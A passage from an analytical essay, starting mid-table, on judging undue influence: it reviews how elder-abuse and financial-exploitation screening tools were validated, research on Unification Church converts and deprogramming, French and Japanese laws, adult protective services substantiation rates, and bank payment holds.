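| Influencer has access to her home | Yes | Yes |
| Uses affection, sex, intimidation or coercion | Yes | Yes, affection |
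| New beneficiary in her will | Yes | Yes |
| Gift excessive for the length of the relationship | Yes | Arguably |
| Isolates her from visitors, telephone or mail | Yes | No |
| Instils distrust and fear | Yes | No |
| Makes false claims | Yes | No |
| Changes her usual lawyer | Yes | No |
| Rushes her into decisions | Yes | No |

The first seven boxes hardly differ between the two cases, and they include at least one from each group, so the worker could tick all four summary boxes for the happy widow too. The five boxes that do differ all concern actions or tactics. The summary reduces these to one statement, that the suspected influencer has taken "steps suggestive of undue influence", and a hasty worker could justify ticking it by his affection alone.

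In reality the worker would not know all the facts. She could fill in most of the first seven boxes from the children's account, but the other five require her to find out why something happened. If the son complains that the partner always says his mother is asleep, she may really be asleep. The widow's belief that her children only want her money may come from her partner, from something the children said, or from illness. Herrmann and colleagues explain that early dementia can make people suspicious of those closest to them, and they find this common in will disputes. To choose between these explanations, the worker would need to speak to the widow alone, see the supposed tax bill and ask who found the lawyer.

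The worker might also fill in a second form about the person who made the accusation. If the daughter falsely tells her mother that the man has a criminal record, and threatens never to visit again if they marry, the worker could tick the boxes for false claims, distrust and pressure on the daughter's form.

### Nobody has tested the indicators

Herrmann and colleagues (2021) knew of no study that had assessed the reliability or validity of CUIST or any other formal tool for undue influence. A tool is reliable if two workers who assess the same client reach the same answer, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. The individual markers are also untested, so nobody knows which must be present in a case of undue influence or which would be enough to establish one. Plotkin, Spar and Horwitz (2016) reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing Undue Influence*, and Quinn, Nerenberg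 and colleagues themselves left the testing of reliability and validity to future work.

That work does not seem to have appeared. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Detection and Screening Instruments* includes CUIST among the tools for APS workers but also warns that elder abuse screening has no gold standard. Recent validation studies cover related problems. Researchers in Japan have tested a tool for assessing the mental capacity to make a will (*Development and Psychometric Validation of the Testamentary Capacity Assessment Screening Tool*). Ojifinni and Uchendu (2026) surveyed 1,119 caregivers to test ten questions about abuse (*Development and validation of the screening tool for identifying elder abuse*).

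### A tested tool for elder abuse

The ED Senior AID tool, which nurses use to screen for elder abuse in hospital emergency departments, shows what a proper test involves. Platts-Mills (2020) describes two stages of testing in *Prospective Multicenter Validation of a Screening Tool to Identify Elder Abuse*. In the first, his team put 15 questions to 259 patients aged 65 and over, with relatives and carers out of the room, and kept the six whose answers best matched the interviewer's suspicion of abuse. Those six identified 94% of the suspected cases and cleared 90% of the other patients. But the interviewer had both asked the questions and formed the suspicion, so this was not an independent check.

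In the second stage, nurses screened 916 patients at three hospitals, and 33 screened positive. A panel of two social workers, two doctors and a nurse then reviewed medical records and a social worker's detailed interview for all 33, and for about a tenth of the patients who had screened negative. When the panel did not know the screening results, it found abuse in 16 of the 33 positives and one of the 92 negatives. On these figures, the tool had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 84%.

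The sensitivity figure is probably too high, because the panel did not review 791 of the patients who screened negative. If those patients were like the 92 it did review, about ten abused patients screened negative in total, and the tool found 16 of about 26, or a little over 60%. Specificity would rise to about 98%. This correction extrapolates from a single missed case among the 92. Platts-Mills calculated that in the extreme case, where all the unreviewed patients were victims, sensitivity would be only 2%.

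When the panel learned the screening results, it raised its count of abuse cases among the 33 positives from 16 to 28. Platts-Mills suspects that the social workers' interviews had missed some abuse, which the screening answers then revealed. The panel may also have become more inclined to see abuse once it knew that a nurse had suspected it. That possibility is a reason for care with CUIST, because an APS worker always knows that somebody has made a report.

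In the first stage, three-quarters of the 17 suspected victims reported often being sad or lonely, but so did a third of the other 242 patients, a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3. Two patients in each group reported that someone had tried to force them to sign papers or use their money against their will, a ratio of about 14. Four people are far too few to rely on, but the pattern fits the idea that the best signs are those that innocent relationships rarely produce.

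The tool cannot be used as it is to screen for undue influence, however accurate it is. Its questions cover threats, insults, injury, neglected care and forced signatures, which a victim usually knows about. The manipulated widow believes the tax bill is real and trusts her partner, so she could truthfully answer no to every question.

Even tools for detecting abuse often have weak evidence behind them. *Psychometric properties of instruments for measuring abuse of older people* assessed 33 studies of whether the questions in such tools were relevant, and rated 25 of the studies doubtful and three inadequate. In *Measuring Utility of VASS Elder Mistreatment Screener*, Tuseth, Dong and Bergren (2021) compared a ten-question screen with a 56-item questionnaire, using data from 3,157 older Chinese Americans. The screen missed 365 of the 637 people who reported mistreatment on the longer questionnaire.

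### Lichtenberg's financial scales

Peter Lichtenberg, a psychologist at Wayne State University, has developed several scales that deal with money. According to *When Grandpa Gave Away the Farm* (2020), published by the US Department of Justice's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, his team tried the full 68-item rating scale on 200 older people who had recently made a major financial decision or were about to. Adult Protective Services workers, lawyers and financial professionals used a ten-item screening scale with another 213 people, and 150 relatives and friends answered a third version about someone they cared for.

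The screening scale had excellent internal consistency, meaning that people's answers to its questions fitted together well, but a scale can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Campbell, Gross and Lichtenberg (2019), in *Cross-validation of the screening scale in an adult protective services sample*, tested whether the scale could detect financial exploitation in 105 adult protective services (APS) cases. They reported excellent results, but they compared the scale with the judgment of the APS workers who had used it. The first stage of the ED Senior AID study had the same weakness.

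Lichtenberg's Financial Exploitation Vulnerability Scale has been better tested. Its 17 questions cover matters such as money worries, financial strain in relationships, and whether anyone is likely to want to take the person's money. Weissberger, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hebrew version of the financial exploitation vulnerability scale*, write that the American developers compared 78 people who reported exploitation with 164 who did not, and confirmed 40 of the 78 cases from bank and credit card records. A randomly chosen victim would score higher than a randomly chosen non-victim 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a new sample of 114 people, the figure fell to 68%. Some fall was likely, because the developers had selected questions that separated victims from non-victims.

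Weissberger and colleagues then gave the scale to 1,281 older Israelis. Those who said someone had taken advantage of them financially after age 50 scored higher than the rest. This doesn't prove that the scale can predict exploitation, because losing money also gives people a reason to worry about it. People with lower incomes scored higher too.

The researchers chose to measure vulnerability partly because victims are hard to study. If about one older person in 20 suffers financial exploitation each year, a sample of 300 will contain only about 15 victims, but all 300 can have a vulnerability score. This makes research easier, but it measures who is vulnerable rather than who has been exploited. *The LFDSS Detects High-Risk Financial Decision-Making in Cognitively Vulnerable Older Adults* (Campbell and Lichtenberg, 2019) found that people with cognitive impairment were more likely than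 healthy people to score in the high-risk range on the screening scale. *Cross-Validation of the Lichtenberg Financial Decision Rating Scale* (Flores and Lichtenberg, 2022), a study of 95 people, found that scores on the long scale were related to executive functioning, the mental skills used in planning and self-control.

A happy widow with a failing memory might therefore score as high risk, while a sharp widow whose partner was deceiving her might not. The schoolteacher Odorizzi might well have scored as low risk a week before he signed his resignation. The long scale includes some questions about undue influence, but Blum and Gómez-Durán point out that these mainly detect the kinds that resemble duress.

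### Whether doctors should screen everyone

In *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults* (2025), the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises American doctors, concluded, as it had in 2018, that there was too little evidence to say whether routinely screening older or vulnerable adults for abuse by carers does more good than harm. The possible harms include shame, retaliation or abandonment by the abuser, and stigma after a false positive. The conclusion covers only people without recognized signs of abuse, so it doesn't justify ignoring a bruise or a frightened patient.

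The same panel recommends screening women of reproductive age for violence by a partner. One important difference is that trials with pregnant women and new mothers found that support over many visits after screening could help, while brief counselling and a list of services generally did not. A screening programme for undue influence would need both a helpful response and an accurate test, and no test has yet been proven.

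### What a medical expert can tell a court

In a survey that Plotkin and colleagues cite, 84% of 119 American probate judges called expert evidence on undue influence somewhat or extremely influential. But the experts disagree about what they are qualified to say.

The IPA's task force wants the expert to look at all three groups of red flags, including changes in the person's wills over the years. It holds that undue influence becomes more likely as the number of flags increases, but that the court must decide whether it occurred. One argument for this broad approach is that someone has to put the evidence together, and a psychiatrist may notice that a sudden change of heirs began with a delusion. Blum and Gómez-Durán also prefer a broad assessment. They complain that many psychiatrists and neuropsychologists concentrate on cognitive tests, although a mentally healthy person can be a victim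 too.

Herrmann and colleagues think the expert should mainly assess the person's susceptibility, using medical records, an examination and the history. They accept that a marked change in someone's wills may be among the strongest signs of undue influence, but think the court should interpret it. Plotkin and colleagues similarly argue that experts can say most about vulnerability, less about the influencer's authority, even less about tactics, and nothing about whether the result was fair.

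The evidence better supports the narrower view. Doctors can test memory, but their training doesn't make them better than other people at telling whether a partner lied about a tax bill. If a psychiatrist counts unvalidated red flags, a judge may give the total too much weight.

Evidence of susceptibility can also mislead a court. Herrmann and colleagues argue that for someone who is confused, depressed and isolated, even modest influence may be undue. That is reasonable, but it could make a new partner's ordinary affection for a frail widow look sinister. The expert could reduce this risk by explaining that susceptibility would be the same whether or not anyone had taken advantage of it.

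Plotkin and colleagues allow a possible exception for an expert who examined the person around the time she made the will. They suggest finding out whether she could say no to the alleged influencer.

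## Follow-up studies of religious converts

Researchers studying religious conversion met people who had only agreed to hear some lectures, and followed them until they went home, joined, or joined and later left. The people who went home are a natural comparison group because they had met the same recruiters and heard the same lectures as those who joined. The checklists, by contrast, had to start from suspected victims.

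Most of this work concerns the Unification Church, which the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954. Its Western recruits in the 1970s were mostly young, white, well educated and middle class. They gave up their careers, raised money on the street for long hours and married partners whom Moon chose for them. Barker (2018) writes in *The Unification Church* that their bewildered parents could explain this only as a form of brainwashing that hardly anyone could resist or undo. Sociologists already knew the church well. Snow and Phillips note in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* that the 1965 model of conversion, with its "neutralized" outside attachments, came from fieldwork among Moon's early American followers. The church also recruited through residential workshops, so researchers could count how many guests remained after each stage.

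### Who stayed after the weekend

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter tested guests at several points during a 21-day sequence of American workshops and published the results in *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980). After the first two days, 71% left. Those who stayed felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. The 9% who eventually joined felt no closer to the group and accepted no more of its creed than those who dropped out late, but they had weaker personal ties outside it.

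This last finding has become well known, but it rests on very few people. Galanter studied 104 guests, so about nine joined and about 21 dropped out late. If two or three of the nine had had closer friends, the difference might have disappeared. The finding is also ambiguous, because people with few outside ties have both less to lose by joining a commune and fewer friends who might talk them out of a mistake. In Britain, Barker thought that a typical convert might well have had a large circle of friends, though some had been fairly isolated (*Living the Divine Principle*, 1978).

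Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, did the largest study. A member of the Unification Church approached her because he was worried that another sociologist was relying on the press and one disaffected former member. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), she recalls that it took about two years to agree terms, which included independent funding and a full list of British members for random sampling. She interviewed members for eight hours or more at a time, lived in their centres, and gave questionnaires to members and to people outside the church. The archive entry by Field, *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church*, lists 224 members, 217 workshop guests and 1,621 people who had applied to attend.

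Barker then followed more than a thousand people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left voluntarily within two years. Her book on the study, *The Making of a Moonie*, appeared in 1984. About 4% of the guests were full-time members two years later, according to Sexton's review of the book in The Spectator, *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (1984).

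### What the refusals refute

Barker was testing the claim, which opponents of the church had made to parents since the mid-1970s, that its techniques were almost irresistible and irreversible. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, describes the usual account of this idea's origins, which runs from the Soviet purge trials of the 1930s through Chinese communism to the prisoner-of-war camps of the Korean War. Barker reasoned in *In God's Name* that if the claim were true, the setting alone would decide the outcome and all the guests would become members. The setting was certainly strong, since guests spent the weekend cut off from the outside world, had little chance to talk without a member present, and were often accompanied even to the bathroom. Yet nine in ten went home without joining. Barker later found that most of the first generation of children born to members and raised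 in the church had also left.

This is enough to reject the claim as parents heard it, but it does not show that nobody was overpowered. Michael Langone, a psychologist and a leading critic of cults, has replied that nearly 4% is a remarkable yield for a brief workshop. Only about 1% of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward when called, and they then returned to their jobs and families instead of becoming full-time missionaries. Other defenders of the idea of mind control add that no responsible advocate ever said it worked on everyone. They have a point, since a low success rate does not rule out manipulation.

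Langone's comparison exaggerates how effective the workshop was at recruiting, though. Everyone there had agreed to give up a weekend to hear about a new way of life, whereas a stadium crowd includes the curious and many people who are already devout. Guests on a residential retreat at a convent that is looking for novices would be a fairer comparison.

Even with a perfect comparison, the number of people who join cannot show how they came to join. If ten out of a hundred guests become members, all ten may have liked what they heard, or six may have liked it while the workshop wore down the other four. Departures are not much more informative, because people also leave violent marriages and fraudulent investment schemes. If someone leaves after six months, the church's hold on him was not permanent, but he may have left because he found out what he had been deceived into joining.

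Barker's comparison of joiners with other people is better evidence. If the workshop worked by overpowering weak minds, the joiners should have been unusually suggestible, and they were not. They tended to be idealists looking for a religious answer to the world's problems. Sexton reports that the question that best separated members from others was what ideals they had held when the church first approached them. Members often said they had wanted "something" but did not know what. This suggests that what people brought to the workshop affected what they did afterwards.

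This evidence has two weaknesses. First, members described their earlier ideals only after joining, when they may already have been retelling their past to fit the new belief. Second, finding prior sympathy among workshop guests does not show that the workshop put no improper pressure on them. Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, cite a 1956 review of the Korean War prisoners, which concluded that those who truly embraced their captors' ideas had been somewhat sympathetic to them beforehand. They make a good argument from this against the theory that brainwashing can implant any belief in anyone, but the men were still prisoners, so their prior sympathy did not mean they were free from coercion.

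### Deception and control

Whether a recruit knew which organization he was joining is easier to check, and it matters under Barker's own definition of choice. In her view, a person chooses when he can foresee two or more possible futures and decides between them using his past experience and existing values. A guest who doesn't know which organization is recruiting him cannot do this. According to Sexton, 18% of American members said they had not realized they were joining Moon's church until after they had joined. The true share among recruits was probably higher, because anyone who found out and left over it would no longer have been a member when researchers asked.

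The best-known complaints came from northern California, where the Unification Church ran a training centre at Boonville. Critics and some former members thought the centre's methods were more systematic and effective than those used elsewhere, and some British members considered the Americans fanatics. The New York Review of Books described a recruit called Chris who went from his first dinner with the group in Berkeley to full-time membership in barely six weeks. By then he had learned the doctrine of "heavenly deception" and was selling flowers on the street, telling buyers that the money would go to deprived children when it went into Moon's bank accounts. When accused of failing to identify itself to prospective members, the church compared itself with other missionary churches. It also promised to encourage members who had lost touch with their parents to contact them.

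If the same beliefs attracted far more people at Boonville than in London, the recruiters' methods might explain the difference, although Boonville may also have attracted different guests. Nobody seems to have tested this by telling half the guests at the outset who was running the workshop. If those guests had then joined at a lower rate than the rest, the disclosure would have been the reason.

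In 1988 the Supreme Court of California considered the case of David Molko, a young law graduate whose recruiters had denied any religious connection. He went to Boonville and stayed after learning who they were. He left after deprogrammers hired by his parents seized him, then sued the church. The court let his fraud claim proceed. Anthony and Robbins object that the judges accepted brainwashing as real and effective, but the claim depended on a lie that a jury could investigate. The false tax bill in the hypothetical case of the widow is the same kind of evidence.

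The psychologist Margaret Singer was the main expert witness for the view that recruits lost more than information. She had interviewed nearly 300 current and former members of various groups and thought their accounts were strikingly similar. She said the groups narrowed people's attention, limited their relationships and taught them to distrust reasoning. She and Richard Ofshe, a sociologist at Berkeley, argued that the newer groups attacked a person's sense of self-worth and emotional stability, whereas Chinese interrogators had mainly attacked political opinions.

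Hundreds of similar accounts are good evidence that such pressure existed. They cannot show how often it occurred or whether it explains why people joined, because Singer met few of the guests who went home without joining. Many of her informants had also been through counselling or deprogramming that gave them a shared vocabulary. One critic of the church knew its doctrine and loathed its politics before attending a week-long course at its seminary in Barrytown, New York, but was seriously doubting long-held beliefs after two days. This is only one account, but it makes it hard to believe that the setting itself had no influence.

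In the 1980s the American Psychological Association (APA) asked Singer to lead a task force, known as DIMPAC, on deceptive and indirect techniques of persuasion and control. In May 1987 one of the APA's boards rejected the task force's report because it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board added that it did not have enough information to take a position, but opponents of the brainwashing theory have often quoted the rejection as if the APA had declared the theory false.

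The scholars on the other side also had reasons to be selective. In *Religious Movements* (1986), Barker described how the Unification Church and other groups paid for academic conferences and how sociologists quarrelled over whether to attend, which she had defended. In her 1995 presidential address to the Society for the Scientific Study of Religion, she admitted that social scientists had sometimes withheld unflattering information about the movements because they feared that others would use it to justify deprogramming. A shortage of reported abuses in the sociological literature of the period is therefore weak evidence that abuses were rare. Her count of workshop guests is unaffected, since anybody would have counted them the same way.

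### Conservatorships and kidnappings

Many families acted before the research was done. In March 1977 the parents of five adult members of the Unification Church went to court in San Francisco, and after a twelve-day hearing a judge made them temporary conservators of their children. California law then allowed this for anyone likely to be deceived by "artful or designing persons". In *Katz v. Superior Court*, decided later that year, the Court of Appeal found these words too vague to justify taking away a believer's liberty. It held that the state could not hand believers over for treatment against their will unless they were gravely disabled. The judges also saw that deciding whether faith or coercive persuasion had changed the five would require judging the faith itself. The court in *Allcard v Skinner* had avoided this problem because it had to examine only a gift.

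One of the five, Barbara Underwood, later left the church, feeling exploited, and married a former member who had testified at the hearing. Her parents may have been right about the church, but her later regret does not prove that she was incapable of deciding for herself in 1977, when she was an adult and told the court plainly what she wanted.

From the early 1970s, other parents hired deprogrammers, sometimes for tens of thousands of dollars, to abduct converts and hold them until they renounced their faith. Many people sympathized. In January 1979, weeks after more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana, researchers surveyed residents of Washington, DC. Almost a third were willing to see cult members forced to rejoin their families, and over a quarter disliked a cult that the researchers had made up. Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, observes that close-knit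 groups also upset relatives because they act as substitute families and because converts abandon promising careers. Both happen whether or not anyone has coerced the convert.

Judging by Barker's figures, abduction could achieve little. About six of every ten people who joined in London would leave within two years anyway, so kidnapping all ten could change where at most four of them ended up, although it might get the others out some months sooner. But all ten would be held captive, and Barker mentions allegations that some captives suffered violence or rape. Some escaped and returned to the church more fanatical than before, and no longer trusted their parents. In terms of the earlier formula, the harm of a false positive was enormous and the benefit in a true case was much smaller than parents believed.

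Deprogrammers also seized people from groups that few would call cults. Jason Scott was 18 and belonged to a Pentecostal church in Washington State when his mother, who had left it, hired the deprogrammer Rick Ross in 1991. Ross's team held him for five days before he pretended to give in, got away and went to the police. In 1995 a jury awarded him nearly $5 million in damages against Ross, two associates and the Cult Awareness Network, whose volunteer had referred his mother to Ross. The network went bankrupt. In 1987 a court had convicted a committee member of the British anti-cult group FAIR of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist.

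The practice lasted longer in Japan. Toru Goto's relatives confined him in apartments for more than twelve years, from 1995 to 2008, to make him leave the Unification Church. He was still a believer when they let him go and later won damages from them.

### New laws in France and Japan

France has tried to punish the influencer instead of confining the convert. A 2001 law made it an offence to abuse the weakness of someone in a state of psychological subjection. An act of 10 May 2024 on sectarian abuses (*dérives sectaires*) also made it an offence to put or keep someone in that state. The prosecution must prove that the accused used serious or repeated pressure, or techniques likely to alter the person's judgment, and that this seriously damaged the person's health or led them to an act or omission that gravely harmed them. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €375,000,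 with higher maximums if the victim is a minor or otherwise vulnerable.

The requirement of grave harm protects most sincere converts, even those whose families are appalled. Barker's percentages would be a poor defence to such a charge, because a technique can alter one person's judgment even if nine others resisted it. The phrase about techniques likely to alter judgment is the weak point, because it could describe fasting, chanting or a silent retreat. A court that relied on that phrase alone would face the difficulty that the Californian judges recognized in *Katz*. Evidence of threats, lies or a refusal to let someone leave would be a much safer basis for a decision.

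Japan has focused on fundraising. *Geopolitical Mission Strategy*, a study of the Unification Church, notes that Japanese courts have found the church's recruiting illegal and its fundraising fraudulent, including its sales of spiritual goods. This became a national scandal in July 2022, when a man whose mother had ruined herself financially by donating to the church shot and killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe. That December, parliament restricted abusive requests for donations. In October 2023 the government asked the Tokyo District Court to dissolve the church as a religious corporation. The court ordered the dissolution in March 2025, citing the scale of the harm from unlawful solicitation, and the church appealed. Dissolution removes the church's legal status and tax privileges but doesn't restrict its members' beliefs or worship.

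A ruling by Japan's Supreme Court in July 2024 bears more directly on individual cases. A woman who had given the church more than 100 million yen signed a promise at 86 not to ask for any of it back, and within months doctors diagnosed her with dementia. The lower courts had held her to the promise, but the Supreme Court declared it void and sent the case back for a fuller look at how the church had obtained the donations. Careful, honest recipients and manipulators would both want a signed statement that a gift was made freely.

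### Joiners, leavers and people who came to harm

Few traits of converts help distinguish undue influence from a legitimate change of heart. Greil and Rudy compared studies of different groups and found only two things that conversion always seemed to need, emotional bonds with members and intensive contact with them. People also need both to fall in love or make friends in a choir. Barker mocked another study that attributed joining to idealism, rebellion, dead-end jobs and the search for a family, security, adventure or attention, writing that anyone who believed all this might wonder why every young adult had not joined.

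Unhappiness before joining is no better as a sign of undue influence. Galanter, Rabkin and colleagues surveyed 237 members of the Unification Church for *The "Moonies"* (1979). They reported more distress before converting than a matched group and an improvement afterward, though their well-being was still below average. Recruiters may have preyed on their distress, or the members may have found something that helped.

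Former members differ most according to how they left. Those who were deprogrammed condemn the movement much more than those who left on their own. At a FAIR meeting that Barker attended, four former members said that the ideas and enthusiasm had attracted them and that they had later become disillusioned or wanted to move on. Relatives in the audience, who wanted to hear about brainwashing, shouted them down. Deprogrammers may have taught people to see themselves as victims, but families may also have intervened in the worst cases, and the studies cannot separate the two effects.

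Converts who give a mild account of joining may still have been harmed later. When the sociologist James Beckford interviewed 26 former members, mainly in Britain, even most of those who had left without a deprogrammer described nightmares or other frightening experiences afterwards. They complained of exhaustion, poor food, constant fundraising, rigid leaders and continual belittling, and few had left because they stopped believing. Of the 66 former members Galanter followed up, 36% reported serious emotional problems. Without a comparison group, such as people recovering from a divorce, it is hard to say how much of this came from the church and how much from losing one's friends, home and purpose all at once.

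These complaints are about life after joining, and some later researchers think coercion is generally more useful for keeping members than for recruiting them. Barker gives the clear example of a woman she calls Amy, who joined a different movement after answering an advertisement for yoga classes. Amy liked its mixture of meditation and help for the poor, and on Barker's definition she chose it freely. Over time the movement separated her from her family and discouraged close friendships between members. When she voiced doubts, her superiors told her to surrender more completely. At a remote training centre in South America she went short of food and sleep, and suffered sexual abuse presented to her as a lesson in detachment. She ended up in prison for her part in an attempted hijacking.

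An investigator who had asked only how Amy joined would have found nothing wrong. Asking only how a widow's new relationship began could likewise miss the problem if her partner was kind and honest until he moved in. A relative who wants to know whether a convert is in trouble will therefore learn more from how the group treats her now than from how quickly she converted or how strange her beliefs are. Useful questions are whether she can disagree without punishment, see old friends alone, get enough sleep, and leave for a week and come back. Contented members of strict monasteries would fail some of these tests, and nobody has counted how many.

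## Records of referrals, investigations and payment holds

In the 1970s, some parents who suspected brainwashing hired people to kidnap their children. Today a relative who suspects undue influence can report it to an adult protection agency or a bank, and in Britain a teacher who worries about a pupil's politics can refer the pupil to the police. These institutions' records show how often officials agreed with the person who raised the concern, but it is much harder to learn from them how often the officials were right or what happened to people who were suspected without good reason.

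### Adult protective services

Every American state has an adult protective services programme like California's, and most also cover younger adults with disabilities. According to the Administration for Community Living's *Adult Maltreatment Data Report 2023*, these programmes received 1,531,766 reports in the year to September 2023 and accepted 57.8% of them for investigation. Staff can reject a report they believe if the person or place falls outside the programme's remit. They investigated the cases of 876,236 people and substantiated at least one allegation for 303,338 of them, or 34.6%. Legis1 describes a later Congressional Research Service report that puts the yearly number of reports at nearly 1.6 million.

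Most of these cases have nothing to do with influence, since about two-thirds of the victims were neglecting themselves. Self-neglect is relatively easy to confirm because an investigator can see an empty fridge or an untreated wound. Investigators upheld 45.7% of self-neglect allegations.

Financial exploitation had 47,503 victims. In the 36 states that gave details, investigators upheld only 15.2% of the allegations and found 59.1% unsubstantiated. Another 15.1% were inconclusive, meaning the investigator had some reason to suspect exploitation but too little information to decide. The remaining 10.6% had other outcomes and included allegations that the agency should not have investigated. Like the surveys of financial abuse, these figures do not count cases of undue influence.

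The earlier example assumed that 30% of the cases referred to an adult protection worker were real. For financial exploitation, about that share of allegations would be real if all the upheld and inconclusive ones were true. If only the upheld ones were true, about three in five of the cases flagged by a marker with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be real, instead of four in five.

### Unproven or untrue

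The share of cases that agencies uphold varies widely between states, so a family can't safely take "unsubstantiated" to mean that nothing happened. FOX 13 cites a 2021 report, covering 36 states, in which agencies upheld an average of about 29% of the cases they investigated. This was nearly six times the rate in Utah, which implies a rate of about 5% there. In Virginia, investigators upheld 44% of 29,443 reports, according to Virginia DARS's *Adult Protective Services 2024 At a Glance* (2025), a summary from the state's department for ageing. Michigan News Source gives a rate of 41% for Michigan in the 2024 financial year.

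If agencies upheld all the true reports and no others, a report in Virginia would be about nine times as likely to be true as one in Utah. Several explanations are more likely than people in Utah being that much worse at recognizing abuse.

Agencies investigate different mixtures of cases. Self-neglect made up about 60% of what Virginia's investigators upheld, and financial exploitation made up 17%. The 2,345 instances of financial exploitation they upheld equal about 8% of all their investigations. Agencies also filter reports differently before investigating. Michigan turned away 63% of its referrals, compared with 42% nationally. If its staff dropped the weakest referrals, the rest should have been easier to uphold.

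The standard of proof differs too. Two-thirds of the programmes require the greater weight of the evidence. Some accept credible evidence or reasonable cause, others require clear and convincing evidence, and six have no defined standard. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 40% chance that the man from the bridge club has deceived the widow. She might uphold the report in a state that requires only reasonable cause, but would have to reject it in a state that requires the greater weight of the evidence.

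The quality of investigations can also affect the rate. Advocates in Utah blamed the low rate on understaffing and heavy caseloads, and Nate Crippes, a lawyer at the Disability Law Center, told FOX 13 that the agency was "clearly missing something". He may be right, but the rate could also be low because the agency applies a strict standard or accepts many weak reports. The Federal Register's *Adult Protective Services Functions and Grants Programs* (2024), which sets out the first federal rules for these agencies, also describes wide variation between them.

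Agencies also upheld allegations more often over time, for about a quarter of the people they investigated in 2018 and about a third in 2023. The public may have become better at spotting abuse, but changes in staffing, recording and the kinds of cases reported could easily have caused the same rise.

A report may thus be unsubstantiated because an investigator saw the widow alone, checked the tax bill with the tax office and found that she had chosen freely, or because he knocked twice, got no answer and closed the file. Her children would learn more by asking what he checked than by reading his conclusion. This is also true of an upheld report, since an investigator in a state with a low standard of proof can uphold an allegation that he thinks is probably false.

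An upheld report doesn't by itself give anyone control over the widow's life. She can refuse the agency's services unless a court decides that she cannot make sound decisions about her health and safety. Agencies closed 6.5% of victims' cases because of the victim's decision. In most states an agency can help someone find services without upholding any allegation, so a mistaken report about a lonely widow's partner might still lead to her getting a ride to her doctor.

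### Payment holds and trusted contacts

Banks may see undue influence earlier than anyone else, because the manipulator eventually wants money. Morton and Rosenbaum (2020) trace American banks' duty to detect and report the exploitation of older customers to two federal laws against financial crime, the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA Patriot Act. In December 2024, federal and state regulators published examples of good practice for preventing such exploitation. *2 Practical Ways For Banks To Battle Elder Financial Abuse* (Krebs, Hartman and Stabile, 2025) stresses that their statement created no new duties.

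Reporting a payment doesn't stop it, so regulators and legislatures have also let firms delay payments. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, allows a temporary hold under its Rule 2165 when a firm reasonably believes that someone is exploiting an older or impaired customer. The hold can last up to fifteen days, or longer if a regulator or court agrees (Rininger, 2023). Under Rule 4512, firms must give older customers a chance to name a trusted contact whom the firm may call if it suspects financial abuse.

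About half of the states had laws giving banks similar powers by March 2025, and more let brokers and investment advisers delay payments, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Newly Enacted North Carolina Law Seeks to Encourage Proactive Efforts*. A bank in North Carolina must release the money early if its own review finds exploitation unlikely or a court orders it to. CUNA Strategic Services' *What Credit Unions Need to Know About New Elder Financial Exploitation Laws* describes another state law that allows delays of five to 30 business days.

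In the United Kingdom, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 let a bank delay a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. The bank must normally explain the delay to the customer, and it must cover any resulting interest or charges. The new American laws that CUNA Strategic Services describes instead protect firms from lawsuits by customers who could not get at their money. A British bank therefore bears some of the cost of delaying a legitimate payment, while an American firm can usually leave that cost to the customer. American firms may need this protection to delay payments at all, but it gives them little reason to find out how often they are wrong.

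The harm a hold does depends on what the payment was for. Suppose a $40,000 transfer looks suspicious, and a hold would have an even chance of saving the money if the transfer is fraudulent. If an honest customer would lose $100 in fees and annoyance, the formula for weighing the two errors justifies a hold whenever the chance of fraud is above about 0.5%. If she would lose a $10,000 deposit on a flat, the chance would have to be above 33%. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two thresholds is a reason for the bank to ask about the customer's deadline before deciding how long to wait.

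A trusted contact can help distinguish the two versions of the widow. If she asks to send $40,000 to pay the invented tax bill, her broker can hold the payment and call her daughter, who may know that she owes no tax. If she wants the same amount for a kitchen in the house she shares with her partner, the call could reveal a relationship she has kept from her daughter. She can reduce this risk by naming a friend as her contact instead. Judging by the Minneapolis daters, a friend is also more likely to know about the partner and the kitchen.

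It is best to name the contact before anyone suspects anything, because a widow who fills in the form after her partner has gained control over her may put down his name.

### Did payment holds reduce exploitation?

The best evidence comes from a study by economists of the laws for brokers and investment advisers. State securities regulators published a model law in 2016 that let financial professionals contact trusted people and stop suspicious payments. States adopted its provisions at different times, and *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) used these differences in timing to estimate the laws' effects. If exploitation falls in one state after its law begins but not in states without one, a nationwide trend cannot explain the fall.

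They found that financial professionals filed fewer reports of elder abuse with the Treasury and, separately, that FBI data showed fewer financial crimes against older people. The FBI data are an important check because an adviser who can now stop a payment and ring the customer's son might not bother to file a report, so the number of reports could fall even if exploitation did not. The effect was stronger for crimes involving large sums and in places where older people were isolated. Bole (2025), in an account from Boston College, where one of the economists works, reports that the number of crimes fell in the 30 states with the new laws but not elsewhere. He adds that professionals told families about the laws, which may have deterred some exploiters.

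Carlin, Umar and Yi (2020), in *Deputization*, estimated a fall of 4% to 6% in suspected cases, and another draft by Carlin and colleagues gives 6% to 9%. That is a worthwhile gain from a law that only permits firms to act, though it does not prevent most exploitation. A third draft gives 0.3 fewer cases per county per month by the second year and 0.6 fewer by the fourth, or 7% and 15% of a standard deviation. These figures imply that the standard deviation, which measures how widely the monthly counts vary, was about four cases. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary for general readers, misreported the 15% as a 15% cut in abuse. If a typical county had ten cases a month, 0.6 fewer would be a cut of only 6%.

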